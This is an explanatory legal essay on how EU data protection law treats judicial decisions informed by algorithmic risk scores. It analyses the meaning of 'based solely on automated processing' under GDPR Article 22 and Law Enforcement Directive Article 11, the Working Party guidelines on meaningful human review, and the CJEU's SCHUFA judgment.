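# Algorithmic scores as one input to a judge's decision, and the legal test of "based solely on automated processing"

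## What does "based solely on automated processing" mean, and why does it matter to a court?

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may have the police file, the arguments at the hearing and a risk score, which is a number or category estimating how likely the person is to reoffend, miss court or do harm. Suppose the score is "high" and the judge orders detention. European data protection law restricts decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing", and whether the restriction covers this order depends on how the judge used the score. If the judge weighed it against the file and the arguments, the score was a complementary input, meaning an algorithmic output considered alongside other material before deciding. If the judge got through forty cases that morning and signed whatever the score suggested, the judge arguably contributed nothing to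 the decision, and the restriction may apply.

The restriction appears in two laws that the EU adopted on 27 April 2016. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers civil courts, companies and public offices. Article 11 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, covers criminal courts. Both articles use the phrase "based solely on automated processing" without defining it.

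### What a risk score is

A risk score comes from statistically comparing one person with the records of many others. Ugwudike, in *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms* (2025), traces the method to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess looked for facts about prisoners that went with success or failure on parole, tested them on past cases and built a scoring tool from them. Many current tools work similarly. The developer fits a model, often a logistic regression, to old cases with known outcomes. The model weights each factor, adds the weighted factors together and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The outcome is typically reconviction within two years of finishing a sentence. The factors include age, gender, criminal record, housing, schooling, work, family relationships, drink and drugs, and the assessor's view of the person's attitudes.

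A risk score based on group data describes the group. If 60 of every 100 past offenders with a certain profile reoffended, the next person with that profile scores about 0.6, but the score doesn't show whether he is like the 60 who reoffended or the 40 who didn't. Ugwudike objects that courts still use such scores to make decisions about individuals. In data protection law, such scoring is called profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person.

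Courts encounter scores at several stages of a criminal case. Before trial, a score can inform the choice between release, bail and detention. The Public Safety Assessment, used in many American counties, is based on nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record. At sentencing, the judge usually sees the score in a report written by someone else. In England and Wales, a probation officer writes a pre-sentence report that contains both the score and a recommended sentence, and the judge reads the two together. After sentencing, a parole board or, in several European countries, a court can use a score when deciding on early release.

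Outsiders can't easily tell how much the score contributes to a judge's decision. Ugwudike cites Ministry of Justice figures for 2022 showing that courts imposed immediate custody in 89% of cases where a pre-sentence report proposed it. That figure measures how often courts agreed with the officer's whole recommendation, and an officer and a judge who had read the same serious file would often agree even without a score.

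The best-known tools are OASys in the United Kingdom, COMPAS in the United States, and the LSI-R and related tools, which Ugwudike finds in Australia, Canada, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Of these countries, only Sweden belongs to the EU. American and British practice is therefore useful evidence of how judges behave, but much weaker evidence of how European law applies to them.

### The wording of Article 22

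Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives every person a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing", and it expressly counts profiling as such processing. The right applies only if there is a decision, automated processing is its sole basis, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Most court orders easily pass the test of effects. Detention, a prison sentence, an eviction or a ruling on where a child will live changes someone's legal position, whereas a program that assigns hearing rooms does not. A judge's order is also plainly a decision, although the Court of Justice of the EU has had to consider whether the earlier score can count as one too. For a court, the outcome of the legal test therefore depends almost entirely on the word "solely".

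Read literally, "solely" would mean that almost any human act between the algorithm's output and the judge's order, even a signature, takes the decision outside the restriction. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, reject this reading and argue that human involvement must be meaningful. They rely on recent judgments and on guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that advised on EU law until 2018. Meaningful involvement is review by someone who has the authority, competence and information to change the outcome and actually considers changing it. Sign-off that has no real influence on the result is nominal review, and a decision that gets only nominal review is still solely automated.

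The drafters worded Article 22(1) as a right, but the Working Party read it as a general ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Lazcoz and de Hert report that most scholars agree with the Working Party, as do district courts in The Hague and Amsterdam. They name one dissenter, Luca Tosoni, who treats it as a right to object. The difference would matter to a litigant who has never heard of Article 22, because a right to object would protect them only if they used it.

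Article 22(2) then lifts the ban in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, the legislature chooses the safeguards. Lazcoz and de Hert complain that the GDPR does not indicate which ones would be suitable, and national parliaments have chosen quite different ones.

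Contract and consent are of little use to a court, because it has no contract with the parties and consent is hardly free when the person asking for it is about to rule on the case. In practice, a state that wanted fully automated judgments, for example in small debt claims, would have to pass a law allowing them.

Lazcoz and de Hert explain that Article 22 gives humans two different roles. A human must take part in making any decision the ban covers. If an exception applies, the decision may be fully automated, and a human intervenes afterwards if the person affected asks. A court could not defend an automated detention order on the ground that the defendant may request a review the next day, unless a statute had already authorised the automated order.

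### Criminal courts and Article 11

The purpose of the processing determines which of the two laws applies. The Law Enforcement Directive applies when authorities use personal data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crimes or to carry out criminal penalties. This includes pre-trial release, sentencing and, generally, parole. The GDPR applies when a court hears a debt claim, a dismissal case or a dispute over contact with a child. Both laws can apply to the same score at different stages. If the police assess the risk of domestic violence, the Directive applies while officers use the result to investigate, and the GDPR applies once a family judge uses it to rule on contact.

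The two laws also take effect differently. A civil litigant can rely on Article 22 directly, but Article 11 requires member states to enact a prohibition, so a defendant will normally rely on the resulting national statute.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that trigger the rule | Legal effects, or similarly significant ones | An adverse legal effect, or a significant effect |
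| Exceptions | Contract, authorisation by law, explicit consent | Authorisation by law |
| Minimum safeguards | Contract and consent: human intervention, a chance to give one's view, a way to contest. Law: "suitable measures" | Human intervention |
| Sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest; safeguards in either case | Suitable safeguards |
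| Discriminatory profiling | No separate ban | Outright ban |

The word "adverse" in Article 11 does not appear in Article 22. An order releasing a defendant is not adverse to them, so a government could argue that Article 11 does not cover a system that automatically releases low-risk defendants and sends everyone else to a judge. That argument could fail, because Article 11 also covers decisions that significantly affect a person, whether or not the effect is bad, and going home instead of to prison is surely significant.

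The shorter list of exceptions makes only a limited difference, since a civil court, too, could realistically rely only on authorisation by law. But it does mean that a defendant cannot agree to an automated decision in return for a quicker one unless a law provides for it.

Article 11(3) prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. Unlike Article 11(1), it applies even when a decision is not based solely on automated processing, so it may matter more to defendants. A risk score that produced such discrimination would be unlawful even if a judge had conscientiously weighed it against everything else in the file.

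### What depends on the classification

If a court's decision counts as solely automated, it is unlawful unless an exception applies. If one does, the safeguards and the limits on sensitive data still apply. Under the GDPR, there is also a duty to tell the person about the logic involved, which is one source of the much-debated right to an explanation. If the decision does not count as solely automated, Article 22 and the first paragraph of Article 11 impose none of these requirements. The court must still follow the ordinary rules, such as having a legal basis for using the data and ensuring that the data are accurate. Lazcoz and de Hert give profiling that supports a human decision-maker as an example of something the ban does not cover.

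This large legal difference depends on how seriously a judge thought about departing from the score, which is hard to observe. Lazcoz and de Hert note that people have no individual right to learn about the human whose involvement kept their case outside the ban. Data protection authorities can't check under either regime, because EU law bars them from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a defendant who suspects that the judge simply adopted the score has to raise it before another judge.

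Solely and partly automated decisions also probably differ less in their dangers than in their legal treatment. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, contrasts a spam filter, which decides alone, with a bank employee who decides on a loan after reading a computer's credit assessment. The employee's decision is only partly automated, but the study finds that many of the risks of discrimination are similar, since people tend to follow a computer's advice, sometimes because they lack time or skill and sometimes to shift responsibility. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. If judges are prone to it, a legal line between "solely" and "partly" automated decisions will leave some people unprotected who are in much the same position as those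 it protects.

### Where the rule came from

The idea is older than the GDPR and was at first stricter on courts. France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred administrations and companies from using an automated profile as the only basis for a decision that assessed someone's behaviour. Courts could not base such a decision on a profile even in part. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive adopted the milder rule, with the word "solely", and made no special provision for judges.

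In the European Commission's preparatory work on the 1995 Directive, Lazcoz and de Hert found two reasons for wanting a human in the process. People should be able to contest decisions about them, and the organisation that decides should remain responsible for the result instead of blaming its computer. A court hearing already gives people a fairly good chance to contest a decision. Responsibility is less secure when a probation service or a private company has produced the score and the judge cannot see how.

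Article 15 had little effect. Lazcoz and de Hert describe it as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easy to get around. The word "solely" caused much of the problem, since an organisation could add a person at the end of the process and carry on as before. Penalties were also weak. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2019), note that the French authority fined Facebook 150,000 euros in 2017, the maximum it could impose. The 1995 Directive also did not cover the state's activities in criminal law, so it did not apply to the courts most likely to see a risk score.

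The GDPR brought much higher fines. Hoofnagle and colleagues also see in it a clear policy preference for keeping humans in decision-making. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho 2.6 million euros, in part because its automated management of riders lacked the safeguards that Article 22 requires. Courts were slower to use the article. In 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit fraud. It decided the case on the human right to private life and expressly left open whether the system took automated decisions within the meaning of the GDPR. The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023.

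The wording of Article 22 may yet change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. According to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the proposal could have made automated decisions easier to justify in contracts, a change that would hardly affect courts. EDRi also reported that the member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, had removed the rewrite from their first draft. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* (2026), a passage on automated decisions was back in the draft's explanatory recitals by late May.

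The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026). Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Parliament should have one in February. Until the institutions agree on a different text, civil courts apply the 2016 text of Article 22.

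## What is the argument that a judge's review takes the decision outside the rule?

The argument comes from a two-sentence example in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), in which a computer makes what amounts to a recommendation about someone. If a human "reviews and takes account of other factors in making the final decision", the decision is not based solely on automated processing. The example mentions no particular system or profession. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, call it very broad and think it could cover recommendations on anything from job interviews to credit.

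It seems to cover a judge as well. Applied to a judge who has seen a risk score and orders detention, the argument runs as follows:

1. The restriction applies to a decision only if the decision is based solely on automated processing.
2. A decision is not based solely on automated processing if a human reviews the automated recommendation and takes account of other factors in making the final decision.
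3. A risk score is, in effect, a recommendation to the judge.
4. The judge reviews the score and takes account of the police file, the lawyers' arguments and the defendant's own account before making the order.
5. Therefore the detention order is not based solely on automated processing, and the restriction does not apply to it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute one of them. Nobody disputes premise 1, which only restates the law. Premise 2 comes from guidelines, not legislation. Premise 3 assumes that the score comes before the decision, but the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Premise 4 is a factual claim about one judge and one defendant, and a hearing alone does not prove it.

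### The limits that follow the example

The Working Party then qualified the example, saying that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be meaningful, not a token gesture, and the person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should also consider all the relevant data.

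The first version, the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), dates from 3 October 2017 and already contained the example and the warning about fabricated involvement, word for word. The passages around them changed before February 2018.

| | October 2017 draft | February 2018 text |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer should consider | "All the available input and output data" | "All the relevant data" |
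| What the controller should record about the human's part | Nothing | Its degree, and the stage at which it takes place |
| Term for the human's part | Human intervention | Human involvement |
| What is missing when an algorithm decides on a loan | Meaningful human input | A prior and meaningful assessment by a human |

The change in which data must be reviewed matters most to a judge. Under the draft, the judge would have had to look at the tool's inputs and its score. If the developer kept the inputs secret, a court could have declined to review them because they were not "available". The draft also left out facts the tool had never processed, such as a new job or a sister willing to take the defendant in, which are often the main thing a judge can add. "All the relevant data" includes both kinds of information, but it is vaguer, and someone still has to decide what is relevant.

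The duty to record is a limited safeguard. The controller makes the record in a data protection impact assessment, a written study of a system's risks required for high-risk processing. A court administration might write there that a judge reviews every score at the hearing. That entry would describe the intended procedure but would not show what any judge did in a particular case.

The Working Party's other two changes, "involvement" and "prior", make it clearer that a human has to take part before the decision takes effect. "Human intervention" was ambiguous because Article 22(3) also uses it for the later review that a person can request.

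### Does looking at another factor suffice?

On a lenient reading, "takes account of other factors" only requires the judge to look at something besides the score. On a strict reading, those factors must be able to change the result.

Suppose a judge with forty cases opens every file, reads the charge and then follows the score. On the lenient reading, all forty orders fall outside the restriction. On the strict reading, it also matters what the judge would have done if a file had pointed clearly the other way, with weak evidence, a stable home and no missed hearings. If the judge would have made the same order anyway, reading the file had no influence, and the order is still solely automated.

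The strict reading does not require the judge to disagree with the score. A judge who weighs the file seriously and concludes that the score is right has made a human decision. So a high agreement rate (the share of cases in which the judge's decision matches the algorithm's recommendation) doesn't prove on its own that the review was nominal.

The full passage supports the strict reading. The person who "routinely applies" profiles may well have the file open, yet the Working Party asked whether that person had any influence on the result. The requirement that the reviewer have authority also makes little sense on the lenient reading, since a clerk with no power to change anything can read a file as well as a judge can. And if a glance at another document were enough, a controller could satisfy the rule by attaching an extra page to each score.

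The sentence just before the example gives some support to the lenient reading. It explains "based solely" as meaning that there is no human involvement in the decision process. Taken literally, this means any human involvement would take the decision outside the rule. But the paragraph after the example sets out what qualifies as involvement, so this sentence does little to settle which reading is right.

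The Working Party's online loan examples, earlier in the guidelines, are more awkward. In one, a human "decides" on the application using a profile that a computer has generated on its own. In the other, an algorithm decides and the applicant receives the result automatically. Only the algorithm's decision counts as solely automated, yet the human in the first example apparently considers nothing except the profile. By analogy, a judge who looked only at the risk score would be outside the restriction, a more generous result than even the lenient reading gives.

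Stressing the word "decides" is probably the best way to reconcile the passages. The loan officer has a real choice about what to do with the profile, such as whether to lend to someone with a middling score. On this view, the human must influence the decision, and considering other factors is the usual way to do so. A judge could also influence the decision by examining the score alone, if the judge noticed that the tool had counted another person's conviction and set the score aside.

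This does not fully remove the conflict, because an officer who reads only the profile isn't considering all the relevant data. The later passage should prevail because it interprets the word "solely", whereas the loan examples illustrate general categories in an introductory chapter. The guidelines' mortgage example also fits the later passage better, because the bank considers a credit score and humans add "meaningful intervention" before any decision. Still, a government lawyer could quote the online loan example in good faith.

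The word "other" raises a further difficulty, because many risk scores already include the defendant's age, charge and criminal record. A judge who checks the score against the first page of the file may be reading the same facts the tool used. On the strict reading, these facts can change the result only if the judge weighs them differently from the tool or finds a mistake in them. Evidence that was not among the tool's inputs supports premise 4 much better.

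### The same reasoning in gun licences, benefits and gig work

Companies and public bodies have made the same argument about their own staff, often successfully. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna collected more than 70 court rulings, data protection authorities' decisions and opinions, and guidance documents published up to April 2022. In the Netherlands, an applicant for a gun licence fills in an electronic questionnaire, and a program produces the kind of opinion that a psychologist would otherwise give. The chief constable then weighs that opinion together with a background check and the applicant's own account. If the result is negative, the chief constable refuses the licence unless something clearly calls the result into question. The District Court of The Hague held that these decisions were not solely automated.

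The ruling is compatible with the strict reading because the other factors could change the outcome. It also shows that the strict reading may be easy to satisfy, since a court that treated a high risk score as decisive unless the defendant produced clear evidence against it could cite the gun licence case in its defence.

Austria's Federal Administrative Court reached a similar result on an algorithm that estimated jobseekers' prospects. Counsellors made the final decision on support. The employment service had trained them to treat the estimate as one source among several, and its guidelines told them to consider motivation, debt, addiction and housing, which the algorithm could not take into account. The training and guidelines are weaker evidence of what the counsellors did than of what they were told to do.

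The Spanish data protection authority applied a looser test. It accepted that a bank's customer profiling fell outside Article 22 because employees used their own judgement, a criterion that Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe as an outlier. The Portuguese authority was stricter with a university that wanted to use exam-monitoring software. The software would have scored each student's likelihood of cheating, and professors would have decided whether to investigate and whether to annul the exam. The authority objected that the professors had no guidance on how to interpret the scores and might come to confirm them routinely. Many judges could likewise have full authority to ignore a score without clearly understanding what it means.

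Even a careful review procedure does not always take a decision outside Article 22(1). The District Court of Amsterdam accepted the human review behind Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts because two employees had to investigate the software's fraud signal and agree unanimously. In 2023, however, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that automated processing that led to the dismissal of Uber and Ola drivers fell within Article 22(1) (Davis and Schwemer, 2023, *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*).

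### Why a judge looks like a safe case

A judge is much better placed than a fraud analyst or a job counsellor to make a decision that isn't based solely on a score. Judges are independent, so no one may instruct them to follow the score, whereas an analyst answers to a manager. The judge may depart from the score, which has no legal force of its own, and no one can be detained on a "high" rating without the judge's order. The defence can challenge the score at a hearing and bring in facts that the tool never processed. Afterwards the judge normally has to give reasons, which a higher court can examine. A court accepted review by two employees in Uber's risk team as sufficient, at least at first instance, so it seems odd to doubt review by a judge with all these safeguards.

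This argument is strong, and it fully establishes that the judge has authority over the decision, but it doesn't show that the judge actually influences it. The Working Party required a reviewer who could change the decision, and it also treated a decision as solely automated if the human had no actual influence on it. A judge who never seriously considers releasing a defendant with a high score is not using the power to do so.

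Each of the guarantees has this limit. Independence protects a judge from pressure by ministers and litigants, but not from a heavy caseload or a tendency to defer too much to the score. A hearing gives the defence a chance to contest the score, but that chance helps little if the hearing lasts ten minutes and no one mentions the score. Reasons come closest to showing that the judge used the power, because they set out which factors counted. But a judge can follow the score and then list facts that support it, which are easy to find when the tool has counted the same criminal record that appears in the file. The guarantees can't establish how often judges depart from a score they have seen, which is an empirical question.

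The outcome may therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes it as almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision. It is at least as hard for a defendant to prove that a judge did not. The guidelines require the controller to ensure that oversight is meaningful. This is a particular problem for courts, because an administration that told judges how to weigh a score would interfere with the independence on which the argument relies. It can give judges training, time and access to the inputs, but it can't make them think the case through. It seems fair to presume that a judge who held a proper hearing and gave specific reasons made the decision, provided that the defendant can rebut the presumption.

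### How much weight the guidelines carry

The example and the strict passages around it do not bind a court. The Working Party was an advisory body, as the cover of the guidelines states. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. That makes them the common position of Europe's data protection authorities, but only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of Article 22.

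The Court has since agreed with the guidelines that Article 22(1) is a ban. According to *(Il)légalité de la prise de décision automatisée après SCHUFA* (De Cooman and Dejaer, 2024), the Court did not settle how much human involvement takes a decision outside that ban. This uncertainty affects both sides, and a government can hardly rely on the guidelines' example as authority while dismissing the next paragraph as mere guidance.

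Binding case law on related rules favours the strict reading. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024), a speech by a member of the Court of Justice, describes a 2022 judgment on the directive that lets police screen air passengers' booking data. That directive also forbids authorities to take harmful decisions only by reason of automated processing. The Court required officers to review every automated match individually and by non-automated means. Authorities must document the review, and its result must take precedence over the computer's. Otherwise the review would have been of little use, since at least five out of six people the system identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The judgment interprets a different directive, and an officer can check a mistaken match more easily than a judge can check a probability. But the judgment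 treats the power to overrule the machine as the purpose of human review.

An older case that Biltgen discusses shows that the presence of officials is not always enough. Spain had refused entry or visas to two Algerians married to Spanish citizens, solely because Germany had entered alerts about them in a shared database without giving reasons. In 2006 the Court held that the Spanish authorities should first have verified whether the two were a genuine and serious threat. The case concerned free movement, not data protection, so it is only an analogy, but a judge who adopts an unexplained score makes the same mistake.

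### The step into criminal law

Pre-trial detention falls under the Law Enforcement Directive, so using guidelines on the GDPR in this argument requires a reason to apply them to criminal matters. That reason comes mainly from the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion on some key issues of the Law Enforcement Directive (EU 2016/680)* (WP258), adopted on 29 November 2017, between the draft and final versions of the guidelines. The Working Party considered its guidance on the GDPR relevant to the Directive too, though with "important caveats and some specifications".

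WP258 contains much the same standard for the human reviewer, who must have the authority and capability to change the decision and must review all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. In a criminal court, a judge who had settled on detention before the defence spoke would not meet the requirement to consider what the affected person adds, even if the judge had read the file carefully.

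The Working Party, however, placed this standard under the right to obtain human intervention, which applies once a law has authorised an automated decision. Its definition of a solely automated decision referred only to decisions made "without human involvement in the decision process" and did not repeat the example about other factors. A lawyer who uses either the example or the strict standard to classify a detention order therefore has to rely on the general statement that the GDPR guidance is relevant.

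That step is reasonable because the two laws share the key phrase, and a footnote in the final guidelines confirms their relevance to the Directive's similar provisions. It would be strange if a judge's glance at a file counted as involvement in a detention hearing but not in an eviction case. But a government that takes this step also has to accept the limits on the example.

### Scholars on nominal and effective review

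Legal scholars disagreed about the minimum human contribution before the Court of Justice heard a case on it. As De Cooman and Dejaer recount, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that even nominal human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22(1). Zarsky thought in the same year that very limited human interaction was enough. The ordinary meaning of "solely" supports this reading, and so does the drafting history, because the legislature deleted the word "predominantly" from an earlier version of the article.

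The deletion of "predominantly" suggests that lawmakers did not want to cover every decision in which the computer's output carried the most weight. The strict reading doesn't cover all those decisions either. If the file could have changed the judge's mind, the order is outside the restriction even if the score mattered most. The strict reading covers only decisions in which the human had no influence, and the deletion does not show that lawmakers wanted to exempt those.

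Sancho, Binns and Veale, and De Cooman and Dejaer take the opposite view. They argue mainly from the purpose of the rule, since a person faces the same risks when a human rubber-stamps the decision as when no human is involved. The European Commission's 1992 explanation of the earlier rule supports their view. The Commission stated that the rule prohibited the user from strictly applying the system's results, and that a computer could assist a decision but could not be its only basis. A user who applies the results is a human in the process, so the Commission evidently did not think that human involvement was always enough to take a decision outside the rule. The explanation also supports allowing scores as complementary inputs, because the Commission accepted computer assistance where human judgement also plays a part.

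Some more cautious statements concern heavy reliance on automated processing, and they do not imply that a human signature alone takes a decision outside the rule. Hoofnagle and colleagues observed that systems which supplement human judgement "appear to escape the prohibition", and expected Article 22 to apply rarely in practice. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) calls it debatable how far Article 22 covers decisions based largely, but not solely, on automated processing.

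De Cooman and Dejaer mention that Liane Huttner has proposed testing instead whether the algorithm's result can be applied directly, regardless of how significant the human's part is. Courts would find this test easier to use. A bare probability of reoffending would usually fall outside the restriction, because someone has to convert it into an order. An output of "detain" would come closer to being covered. The drawback is that a judge who always detains above a certain number has made the probability directly applicable in practice.

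The United Kingdom has put the stricter idea into legislation. Its amended data protection law treats any decision with "no meaningful human involvement" as solely automated, and it lets a minister define what is meaningful. A human's mere presence is therefore not enough to take a decision outside the rule. Critics cited in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) still say that the new framework is ambiguous and gives organisations an incentive to involve humans in a token way. Even with a statutory definition, it is evidently still a problem to find out what the human did.

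Research on courts and legal tools now considers more than who signs the decision. In *Data protection and judicial automation*, Almada and Dymitruk (2022) include both decision aids and imagined robot judges among the applications that raise specific problems for data protection law. In *When is a decision automated*, Palmiotto (2024) contrasts how organisations use automated decision-making with the legal concept of a "solely automated" decision.

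Davis and Schwemer apply Article 22 most directly to legal decision support. Their example is LEGALESE, a tool that searches for similar past cases to help an official decide matters such as a welfare benefit. They reject both the reassuring conclusion that people draw from the guidelines and the requirement that human involvement be meaningful. They find "no interpretive justification" for that requirement and think it adds another vague step to a confusing article. Their claim that it has no justification seems too strong, because the Commission, in its 1992 explanation, already condemned users who strictly apply a system's results.

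Davis and Schwemer propose looking for the decision earlier in the process. A final decision with human input stays outside Article 22(1), but a ranking, result or score that came before it may be a separate decision, made solely by automated means. The test then depends on how seriously that output affects the person. One objection is that this makes the word "solely" redundant. They reply that the human's decision remains exempt and only the automated stage is covered.

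When a judge has a risk score, this argument challenges premise 3, and it would succeed even if the judge's review were genuine. But Davis and Schwemer accept that the automated output contributes more to the person's position when the human contributes less, so a court would still face the factual problem of finding out how far the judge relied on the score.

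## Can the score itself be the decision, even though a judge decides last?

The Court of Justice (CJEU) answered this question for credit scores on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the German company that had calculated the score. The Court held that producing a credit score is itself a solely automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract, even though the lender decides last. The Court did not discuss scores sent to judges, but its reasoning casts doubt on premise 3 of the argument, which treats the score as a recommendation that comes before the decision.

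### The refused loan

SCHUFA sells information about consumers' creditworthiness. Like a risk score, its credit score predicts a person's behaviour from that of similar people. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong.

SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that it only sent information to its customers, who made the decisions. A probation service could say much the same about the scores it sends to a court.

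OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then sued in the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court suspected that the score normally determined whether a lender would make a contract, and in October 2021 it asked the CJEU whether the score was itself a decision under Article 22(1) of the GDPR.

### How the Court applied the three conditions

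In paragraph 43 of the judgment, the Court divided Article 22(1) into three conditions (a decision, a solely automated basis and sufficiently serious effects), then examined each in turn.

In paragraphs 44 to 46, the Court considered the meaning of "decision", which the GDPR does not define. Article 22(1) covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects, and recital 71, an explanatory passage in the preamble, adds that a decision "may include a measure". The Court concluded that the concept is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability. On this view, a probability of 0.6 can be a decision because of its effect on the person, even if it contains no order and nobody has chosen between options.

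The Court dealt with "solely" in one sentence, at paragraph 47. It considered the condition met because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's activity was profiling and the Wiesbaden court, in its question, had described the score as automatically produced. The Court was examining how the score came about, so it did not ask what the lender's staff had done in reaching the refusal.

The lender's conduct mattered only under the third condition, in paragraphs 48 to 50. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore at least affected the applicant significantly. Because it played "a determining role" in granting credit, the Court held that producing the score was itself a decision.

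Under the Working Party guidelines, a judge's review weighs against applying the restriction on decisions "based solely on automated processing" if the judge had a real influence on the order. Under SCHUFA, the test is how much influence the score had, and a judge and a score can both have a lot. A judge may read the whole file, think hard about releasing the defendant and then order detention mainly because the score is high. The restriction could still apply to the score in that case, even though the judge's review would probably keep the order outside it.

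| How the judge used the score | The detention order | The score |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it and would have done so whatever the file contained | Solely automated | Solely automated decision |
| Seriously considered release, but let the score play the determining role | Outside the restriction | Solely automated decision |
| Gave it limited weight beside the other evidence | Outside the restriction | Outside the restriction |

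The table is based on the assumptions that a computer produced the score without human help and that SCHUFA applies to courts. The middle row is the new one, and the common argument about judges leaves it out because that argument is only about the order.

### The gap in protection

The Court gave practical reasons for its broad reading in paragraphs 61 to 63. The case involved the person being scored, the company that produced the score (SCHUFA) and the lender that used it. If the score counted only as a preparatory act, SCHUFA would escape the requirements of Article 22 even though its score largely settled the outcome. Companies could then avoid the article by dividing the work between them.

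The person's right to information would also be weaker if only the lender were treated as taking a decision. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, someone subject to a solely automated decision can ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA, which knew the logic, would not have to explain it, and the lender might have to but would generally not know it. OQ could have asked both without learning why her score was low.

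The CJEU treated the score as a decision, which placed the duty on the body that has the information and made the score unlawful unless an exception in Article 22(2) applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany's statute on scoring qualified as an exception, because it regulated the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that point to the Wiesbaden court, but warned that SCHUFA would be breaching the ban without a valid legal basis.

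The effect on what consumers must be told about their scores has been considerable. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the same Wiesbaden court ruled on 19 November 2025 in the case of a consumer who had a score of 85.96% and had been refused a loan. The court held that SCHUFA had to explain the specific factors and weights behind the score. The CJEU judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* addresses what such an explanation must contain.

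### A reoffending score sent to a court

Suppose a prison service calculates that a prisoner is 60% likely to reoffend, labels this "high" and sends the result to a court that decides on early release. The judge hears the prisoner, reads the file and refuses release. We can apply the three conditions from SCHUFA to the score one at a time.

The score would very probably count as a decision. A probability of reoffending is the same kind of statement as a probability of repaying a loan, so it is hard to see why only the loan probability should be a decision. Recital 71 also expressly mentions predictions about a person's reliability and behaviour.

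Whether the score is solely automated depends on the tool. The Public Safety Assessment uses only recorded facts, so it closely resembles SCHUFA's calculation. OASys also uses an assessor's view of the offender's attitudes, and a government could argue that this makes the score partly human. Credit data also come from people, such as the creditor who reports an unpaid bill, but reporting an unpaid bill is different from judging whether someone regrets a crime. Paragraph 47 doesn't settle this because nobody in SCHUFA disputed the point.

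The government's case would be stronger if an officer could correct the computed category before sending it to the court. But the warning about nominal review would then apply to the officer. If officers never changed a category, their power to do so would not make the score any less automated.

The third condition is the hardest. Refusing release plainly affects the prisoner, so the question is whether the judge drew strongly on the score. If courts refused release to almost everyone rated "high", the pattern would look like the one in paragraph 48, but it would be weaker evidence that judges relied on the score. A prisoner with a high score often has a long record, and a judge who had never seen the score might refuse release because of that record. A bank considering an online application, by contrast, may have little information besides the score.

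If all three conditions are met, the prison service has taken a solely automated decision about the prisoner, and it needs a law that authorises the decision and provides safeguards. The CJEU listed the safeguards for an authorising law under the GDPR in paragraph 66. They include sound statistical methods, measures to reduce and correct errors, protection against discrimination, and the person's right to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the result. For a prisoner, human intervention could mean that someone in the prison service rechecks the score before the hearing.

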